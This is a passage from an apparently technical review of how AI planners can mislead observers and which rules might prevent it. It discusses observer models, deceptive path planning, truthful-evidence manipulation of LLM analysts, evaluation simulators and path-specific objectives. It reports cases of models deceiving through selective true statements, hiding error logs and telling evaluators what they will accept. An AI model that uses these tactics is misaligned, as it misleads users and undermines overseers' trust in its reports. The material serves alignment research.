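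A model covers another whenever a suitable translation between their features exists. Let $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat e$ be the designer's versions of the true and believed strengths. Suppose some matrix $T$ turns them into the evaluator's, so that $T\hat\lambda(\vec s)=\lambda(\vec s)$ and $T\hat e(o)=e(o)$. Then

$$\lambda(\vec s)\cdot r=\big(T\hat\lambda(\vec s)\big)\cdot r=\hat\lambda(\vec s)\cdot\big(T^{\top}r\big)$$

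and the same step works for $e$. The values $T^{\top}r$ therefore reproduce both the worth of every run and every score. In the grid, $T$ adds up the designer's arrangements that look alike to the evaluator. The matrix only has to exist, and the designer never has to write it down.

### Covering models made from language models

This last point is what makes Lang and Forré hopeful about large AI models. Research on such models has found that many human concepts correspond to directions in their internal activations, which a linear map can read off. So the activations of a capable model that reads the whole run could serve as $\hat\lambda$. For $\hat e$ they need activations with the evaluator's blind spots, and they suggest three sources:

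- The same model, shown only what the evaluator saw. This suits cases where she lacks information and not skill.
- The same model with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tuned to do so.
- An earlier training checkpoint, which may miss the same things that she misses.

The designer would fit a linear function from $\hat e$ to the evaluator's scores and then apply it to $\hat\lambda$. With the first source, this is the same as ordinary RLHF except that the system trained to predict her scores is given only what she read, whereas standard practice gives it everything.

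Lang and Forré call the second source speculative. The method uses a language model's activations, which can still track the truth while the model imitates a person in what it writes. They cite one encouraging result, in which the activations of a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments also predicted people's brain activity in the same tasks. They present their work as theory with toy examples and leave experiments to others. The theory also requires an exact translation, and it is still an open question how badly things go with an approximate one.

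Covering guarantees the right values and scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the model contains the human's beliefs, which a planner with a false-belief limit needs. Lang and Forré give the extreme example of a model whose only feature is "goodness". It reproduces every score but doesn't represent whether she thinks the program works. To enforce the limit, the designer needs the part of $T$ that yields her belief in the false statement. One way to get it is to ask people about that statement after they read various logs, and fit a linear function from $\hat e$ to their answers. This goes beyond what the paper proposes, and it again requires asking people about their beliefs, though only a sample of readers.

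### Data from old behaviour

Any such fit uses reactions to past messages. The skimming observer's belief that a broken program works rises from 0.50 to 0.90 after a clean one-page log, but only to 0.53 after a clean forty-page one. Suppose the old assistant nearly always sent long logs, which account for 98 of 100 recorded reactions. A model that ignores length will predict a belief of about 0.54 after any clean log, which is almost exactly right for 98% of its data. Because the predicted rise is only 0.04, a new planner that limits the predicted rise to 0.05 can send any clean log. It switches to short ones because they win more approval, and each reader's false belief rises by 0.40.

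BEDA's estimator has a milder form of the same weakness, because for the burglar game Li and colleagues trained it on conversations between agents that did not use the condition. Their system does not reward the speaker for finding the estimator's mistakes, which probably limits the damage, whereas the seller trained by Abdulhai and colleagues had that incentive throughout.

The obvious remedy is to collect new reactions and refit the model whenever the planner's behaviour changes. Some of the messages may mislead people, so the designer would want to use paid volunteers and tell them the truth afterwards, as in the conspiracy experiments. The refitted model will then change the planner's behaviour, so the new data will also be slightly out of date.

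### Observers who learn

Even if the planner keeps sending the same messages, its readers may change. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* shows how quickly a fixed observer model can become outdated, in a setting where the agent wants to deceive. The agent travels across a grid map to one of five destinations. The observer is a small neural network, first trained on honest routes, that sees the first 40–60% of each journey and guesses the destination. After each journey, the observer learns the true destination and updates, and the agent learns what the observer guessed. The experiment consisted of 100 runs of 400 consecutive journeys.

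The planners built for a fixed observer, including the ambiguous agent from the earlier user study, did well at first but steadily became less effective. A planner that adjusted its route after every journey stayed effective longer but also declined, because it was always tuned to the observer as they had been on the previous journey, and they had since improved.

The researchers' method tries to anticipate the observer's updates. It lets the planner adapt over a short block of journeys, two in the main experiments, and then finds the starting point that would have given the best result at the end of the block. Repeating this favours starting points that still work after the observer's next update. Throughout, the observer assigned the true destination a lower probability under this method than under any other, though the routes were slightly longer. When the researchers added pirates who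 chased the agent towards the observer's best guess, captures rose under every method as the observer learned, but this method led to the fewest.

An honest planner's good behaviour can make its observer model wrong, because the reader learns from it. Suppose a reader begins as if she had seen ten broken programs, eight of which produced clean logs, so her $q$ is 0.8, and the designer measures this correctly. During a trial period, the company requires the assistant to show every error message, so she sees the errors each time a program fails.

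| Failures she has seen reported | Her $q$ | Rise in her belief if a broken program now gives a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The third column assumes, as before, that she starts at even odds. A planner that still uses the first day's value predicts a rise of 0.03 in every row, so it may send the clean log when the trial ends, even though one reported failure is enough to put her over the limit of 0.05. If the planner updates its model after each failure, the model lags only slightly behind a reader whose trust grows gradually, by about 0.1 in log-odds at first and less later. The lag is larger when trust jumps, for example because an auditor certified the assistant that morning.

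People also learn less reliably than the network on the grid, which received the true destination every time. A manager who never discovers which approved programs were broken has nothing to learn from, so her $q$ may stay at 0.1 however many tidied logs she reads. And a planner that could anticipate a reader's growing trust, as the route planner anticipates its observer, could choose the best moment to exploit it. The false-belief limit would have to hold under the anticipated beliefs, too.

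### Comparing a learned model with people

Neither of the systems above shows how well a language model can predict a person's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues collected ratings of deceptiveness, and BEDA's estimator predicts what other language models know. Showing this requires the test described earlier, which compares a prediction for each person with the belief that person then reports.

A model can have a small average error and still make large errors for individuals. In the conspiracy experiment where belief rose by 13.6 points on average, a model that predicted 13.6 for everyone would have an average error of zero, but it would underestimate the change by more than 26 points for each of the 7% of listeners who moved at least 40. A learned model should at least predict each person's change more accurately than that constant does before a planner relies on it for individual listeners.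 The designer also needs to look separately at the people whose changes the model underestimates most, since a false-belief limit exists to protect them.

The test messages should come from the trained planner. The people tested should also be new, because someone who has already answered questions about ten clean logs will read the eleventh more warily than the customers will.

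## Rules that try to do without an observer model

Guessing an observer model, guarding against a set of them, asking people and fitting a model to data all take work, and each leaves some readers unprotected. A rule that was safe for every reader would make all of this unnecessary. A short argument suggests that no such rule exists:

1. A planner deceives an observer only if she comes to believe something false, so a guarantee against deception is a guarantee about her beliefs.
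2. A message fixes no belief until someone reads it, and observers with different values of $q$ draw different conclusions from the same clean log.
3. For any message there is a possible reader whom it misleads, as the proof about unrestricted model sets shows.
4. So any guarantee about beliefs assumes something about readers.

The conclusion follows, but the assumption can be very weak, like the one that made "it is broken" safe to say under the worst-case constraint. The argument also doesn't show that the planner has to predict beliefs. If a designer can establish once that a kind of message is safe for the people who will receive it, the planner can follow the rule without modelling anyone.

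A designer can also write a rule about something other than the observer's beliefs. The rule could be about whether the planner's statements are true, how much of the evidence it shares, whether its policy is public, what it gains from the observer's beliefs, or what the planner itself believes.

### Truthful statements only

A ban on false statements is easy to enforce, but it allows the clean log, which contains no false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication.

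Language models already do this. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that have to choose between honesty, keeping a confidence and finishing a task. One agent knew a colleague had privately said she would fail at a task. It claimed the task and told the team it wanted to build experience in that kind of work. Before a similar message, another agent reasoned, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts."

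Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, measured how far true statements can mislead. They took 1,090 rumours about six events discussed on Twitter, such as the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. For each rumour, a language model playing three roles picked true fragments about the event, arranged them into a series of posts and checked the posts against the source records. The posts never presented the rumour as an established fact. A second model, playing an analyst who follows the news for a user, read the posts and wrote a report without knowing the rumour. It then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

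Twelve of the fourteen models that played the analyst accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene as the attack began and later reported his death. The analyst concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five analysts voted or when another model reviewed their reports along with the posts.

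The observers in this experiment were language models, so these rates may not hold for human readers. Some of the rumours may also have been true, so believing one was not necessarily an error. And some fragments came close to stating the rumour. One series mentioned reports of a suspect's conversion, and the analyst concluded that he had converted to Islam. Still, the experiment shows that a reader's conclusion can go beyond the statements provided even when every statement passes a truth check.

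Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that flags a series of posts if no single post directly supports the rumour. Passing its assessment to the analyst raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor must be given the conclusion to check, so a planner that used it to vet its own messages would first have to predict what a reader might conclude.

Stricter enforcement of literal truth can also leave readers less well informed. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study a sender who wants a reader to have a high estimate of some quantity $\theta$, as a manager might want investors to think well of a company. The sender knows $s$, which may be an imperfect measure of $\theta$. The literally true report is $s+x$, where $x$ is an error that comes from the limits of the available language, such as accounting rules that simplify complicated transactions.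 The sender chooses the report $r$ that maximises

$$P(r)-\frac{c}{2}(r-s-x)^2-\frac{e}{2}\big(P(r)-\mathbb E[\theta\mid s]\big)^2$$

Here $P(r)$ is the reader's estimate after the report, $c$ is the penalty for lying and $e$ is the penalty for deceiving. Lying means departing from the literal report, and deceiving means leaving the reader with an estimate that differs from the sender's.

Suppose that $\theta$ and $x$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, the sender knows $\theta$ exactly and $e=1$. Solving the paper's equations with $c=0.1$ gives an average exaggeration of 9.1, and the reader's remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ has a variance of only 0.01. With $c=10$, the exaggeration falls to 0.05 but the remaining variance rises to 0.48, because the sender now also passes on the errors of the language.

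Whether a stricter truth rule helps depends on the reader. The reader in this model knows how much the sender exaggerates and subtracts that amount, but someone who took the reports at face value would be much better off under the strict rule. Bertomeu and Cheynel also point out that a literally true message can mislead a reader who expects bias, like the worker who hears 100 kg and believes 80.

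### Full disclosure

A planner could instead show the observer everything it can. To turn this into a rule, a designer needs a way to rank signals that doesn't depend on who reads them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, adapt one from the statistical theory of experiments. Let $P(\cdot\mid s)$ be the probabilities of what the observer sees in state $s$ after one action, and $\hat P(\cdot\mid s)$ the same after another action. The second signal is at most as informative as the first if some random procedure $F$ can generate it from the first without knowing the state:

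$$X\sim P(\cdot\mid s)\;\Rightarrow\;F(X)\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

An action interferes with observations if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the observer a strictly more informative signal. The full log is strictly more informative than the clean one because deleting the error messages turns it into the clean log, and the deleted messages can't be recovered. Suppressing them is therefore interference, whatever the observer's prior and $q$.

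The definition is useful because, by a classic result in decision theory, a person who interprets signals correctly never does worse on average with the more informative of two signals, whatever her prior and goals. The result doesn't hold for people who interpret signals incorrectly. For the onlooker who suspected a feint, a clearer step towards room A was more misleading than an ambiguous one.

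The definition also depends on what the observer sees. Suppose the planner can put an error message on page 1 or page 30 of a log. If the observer reads the whole log, neither choice interferes, because she can turn either version into the other by reordering the pages. If she reads only page 1, putting the error on page 30 hides it. The definition also doesn't rank a table of test results against an error log if each contains something the other lacks.

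No form of disclosure can protect every possible reader. The proof about unrestricted model sets covers raw evidence as well as statements, so it applies even to a reader who sees a program crash on her own screen and takes the crash as evidence that the program works.

#### Helpful assistants that hide information

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what the human observes. In their games, both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on.

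Such an assistant sometimes reveals errors without a rule telling it to. In one example, it installs CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is off. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it earns −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and earns 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. More generally, if the assistant has no private information, there is always a best pair of strategies in which it never interferes.

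The best assistant may have to interfere when it has private information. In another example, the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whichever version she picks will work. The assistant would not need to interfere if it could send messages freely, but Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them.

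An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers without graphics processors, and the assistant wants to know whether she prefers machines that have them. It can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and watch what she picks. This helps it choose for her later, but it also makes her falsely believe that such a machine exists. The false-belief limit would forbid this, so the assistant would have to ask her.

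#### Withholding information from people who make mistakes

People sometimes choose badly even when they have all the facts, which can be a reason to tell them less. Emmons and colleagues assume that a person chooses between two options with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected value and a lower $\beta$ means more mistakes. In their example, a person must pick one of two flags for a command. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If she reads a long manual, she learns which flag is right and how much it is worth. If she reads a short summary, she learns only which flag is right, so she values it at the average, 4.

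When $\beta=1$, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because she picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when she learns from the manual that the correct flag is worth only 1.

This advantage depends on the assumed error rate. The same formula with $\beta=0.25$, a value the paper doesn't work out, gives 2.92 for the summary and 3.26 for the manual. The manual is better whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.77. A planner that assumes $\beta=1$ will withhold the manual to gain 0.07, but if her real $\beta$ is 0.25, she loses 0.34. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every $\beta$ there is some game in which the best assistant interferes, so knowing that someone makes mistakes isn't enough to tell whether she needs more or less information.

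They also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that knew something about some of the products that she didn't and could hide products from her. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. When it knew nothing that she didn't, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. No people took part, and they left tests with human subjects to future work.

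Under full disclosure, a person loses whatever she might gain from a well-chosen summary. But the planner doesn't need to know her prior, her $q$ or her error rate, although it still needs to know what she looks at.

### A published policy

In the CUDA example, what the human can learn from the shortened list depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes incompatible versions, she can infer that the remaining ones are compatible. Otherwise, she may conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, judged from the viewpoint of someone who knows that policy. Under this definition, there is always a best assistant that doesn't interfere.

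They also prove that an observer can form calibrated beliefs if she knows the planner's fixed policy and how the environment works, including the probabilities of its starting states. Her beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things she is 90% sure of are true 90% of the time. The proof treats the planner as part of the environment. The observer tracks every possible history of the world and of what the planner saw. She uses the policy to work out how likely the planner was to act as it did in each history, then applies Bayes' rule to what she sees. Her beliefs stay calibrated even if the planner interferes with her observations, though the interference makes her less certain.

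A policy can keep the observer calibrated and still break the false-belief limit. Suppose half of all programs are broken, 90% of working programs produce clean logs, and the planner announces that it hides the errors in 10% of broken programs. Out of 100 programs, 45 working and 5 broken ones then have clean logs. An observer who knows the policy is 90% sure that a program with a clean log works, and she is right 90% of the time. But for each of the 5 broken programs, her false belief rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and the limit allows a rise of only 0.05. The policy can meet the limit only if the planner never hides errors or hides them in at least 74% of broken programs, at which point she learns almost nothing from a clean log.

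If the planner's policy is published, the planner no longer needs a model of the observer, but the observer needs a model of the planner, which may be even harder to build. A large language model's policy consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read $q$ from them. An auditor's report of how often the planner's clean logs came from broken programs would be more useful.

The observer would then have to find this figure, believe it and use it correctly. She would also need a new one whenever the developer retrained the planner. If the policy changes between uses, Emmons and colleagues require her to know both the initial policy and the rule that updates it. They show that it is enough for her to know calibrated probabilities of the different policies, but then she needs a good model of which planners she is likely to meet.

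### Removing the incentive

An agent that gets no reward from changing the observer's beliefs has no reason to deceive her. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train such an agent. It uses a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. If a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through the observer's belief to the agent's reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that belief. A path-specific objective removes this path during training by scoring each action as if the belief had developed the way it would have after a default action.

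Suppose a planner's reward is 10 times the observer's belief that its program works. A log with the errors deleted raises her belief to 0.90, for a reward of 9, while the full log lowers it to 0.10, for a reward of 1. A path-specific objective could instead use 0.50, the belief she would have had without any log. The reward is then 5 with either log, so the planner leaves the errors in if deleting them takes any effort.

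This method still needs a prediction of what she would believe by default, but the prediction's accuracy matters less than in the false-belief limit. Even an inaccurate default removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on the planner's action, though the error may lower the planner's performance.

#### Two small games

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* tests the method in two small games. In one, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An enemy sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Without any safeguard, it learns to defend even when weak, because avoiding an attack gains it 2 and retreating gains it only 1. When the method cuts the path through the enemy's decision, only the reward for matching its action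 to its strength remains, so the army learns to retreat when weak.

In the other game, the agent can earn reward only by influencing what another player bets on. The method removes this source of reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from and its messages carry no information. This is a serious problem for an assistant that reports on its work, because a report is useful only through its effect on what the reader believes. The method is better suited to a robot whose movements happen to reveal where it is going than to an assistant that writes reports.

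The same experiments include an alternative called shielding, which checks every new policy for deception in every possible situation and rejects those that deceive. It reached the best honest performance in both games. But the check requires knowing how the other player responds, and the researchers held that player's policy fixed, which gave the shield a perfect observer model.

#### Accidental false beliefs

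An agent with no incentive to mislead can still do so by accident. If the clean log in the example above takes up less storage and the planner gets a small reward for saving storage, the planner will send the clean log, and the observer's false belief will rise by 0.40.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require "stability", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad, though they consider it hard to prove. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. The clean log example shows that an observer's beliefs about a program may not be stable, because they depend on what the planner happens to show her.

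Their simulation of an article recommender has the same problem. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and the system is rewarded for clicks. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

The method also lets an agent take advantage of accidents. In another example, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly only by pushing a person off the path into a river. With a path-specific objective, it takes the long way round, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. By the same logic, a planner that had accidentally convinced a manager that a broken program works would have no reason to correct her and might then ask for her approval.

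### Honest reporting of the AI's own beliefs

A designer could instead require the planner to say what it believes, which takes no model of the observer's beliefs. Training a planner to follow this rule is hard, because developers can't directly reward an AI for reporting what it knows if they can't check it. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as a correct one and an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. It assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question asks for the value of one variable, and that the AI is never wrong about what it directly observes. Under further technical conditions, it shows that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI with enough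 information. So rewarding correct answers might seem a good way to train honesty.

However, an evaluator has to decide which answers are correct. An AI could learn to give the answers that the evaluator would judge correct. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, rewards based on her judgements favour the simulator over an honest AI. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, every AI that performs optimally under those rewards in all situations is a simulator.

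Even perfect evaluation during training doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, and the engineer who checks its answers is right about every training example but would miss subtle faults in harder code. An honest AI and a simulator, which predicts what the engineer would say, give the same answers throughout training. If the method selects only on behaviour and nothing else favours one of them, training may produce either. When someone later asks about code that would fool the engineer, the honest AI says the code is broken and the simulator says it works.

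The theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely a simulator is. The theorem might not apply to a method that also examines the AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. The simulator is also unusual because its deception comes from an accurate observer model. It can give the answer the engineer would accept only because it has learned how she judges.

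An honest answer can still mislead the observer. Under this definition, an AI that is 51% sure a program works is honest when it says "it works". An observer who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 0.9 will then be 90% sure that the program works. Reporting the 51% would help, but Friedl and colleagues limit their analysis to plain assertions, which they consider more relevant to current language models.

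#### A predictor with nothing to gain

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what people do with its estimates. Its training must never reward it for the consequences of its predictions. It learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody selects a version because users liked its answers or acted on them.

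The data must also separate facts from claims. If an article states that a bridge is safe, the system records that the author wrote this, and treats the bridge's safety as an unknown that might explain why the author wrote it. When asked whether the bridge is safe, the system should then give its own estimate, not a prediction of what people would say. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

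They call the predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, which allows it to be wrong. They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would cause a specified harm despite a safety check on its outputs:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training increased it at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both factors to be small but do not measure them.

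The bound applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, not to misleading one reader, which takes only a single mistaken estimate or an accurate one that she misreads. The paper also leaves honest mistakes and deliberate misuse out of scope, and describes its design as only a partial solution to the problem of latent knowledge.

The safety check in this design uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. If the harm is a false belief, the predictor has to estimate what the reader will believe, so it becomes an observer model. Unlike an observer model that a planner might train for itself, it isn't rewarded for understating how much a message misleads. But it can still be wrong about people, and a planner that searches through many messages could find the ones the predictor misjudges.

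### The five rules compared

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it still assumes about the observer | How she can still end up with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful statements only | No statement is false | She takes statements literally and concludes nothing beyond them | She reads a clean log and infers that the program works |
| Full disclosure | She gets the most informative signal available at the same cost | The designer knows what she looks at, and she interprets it correctly | The error is on page 30 and she stops at page 1 |
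| A published policy | Her beliefs can be right as often as they claim to be | She knows the policy and the environment, and can do the calculation | The planner rarely hides errors, but has done so this time |
| Removing the incentive | The planner gains nothing by changing her beliefs | Side effects are unlikely to mislead her | The planner deletes the errors to save storage |
| Honest reporting of the AI's own beliefs | Answers match the AI's best guess, if training succeeds | She understands the answer and how sure the AI is | The AI is mistaken, or only 51% sure |
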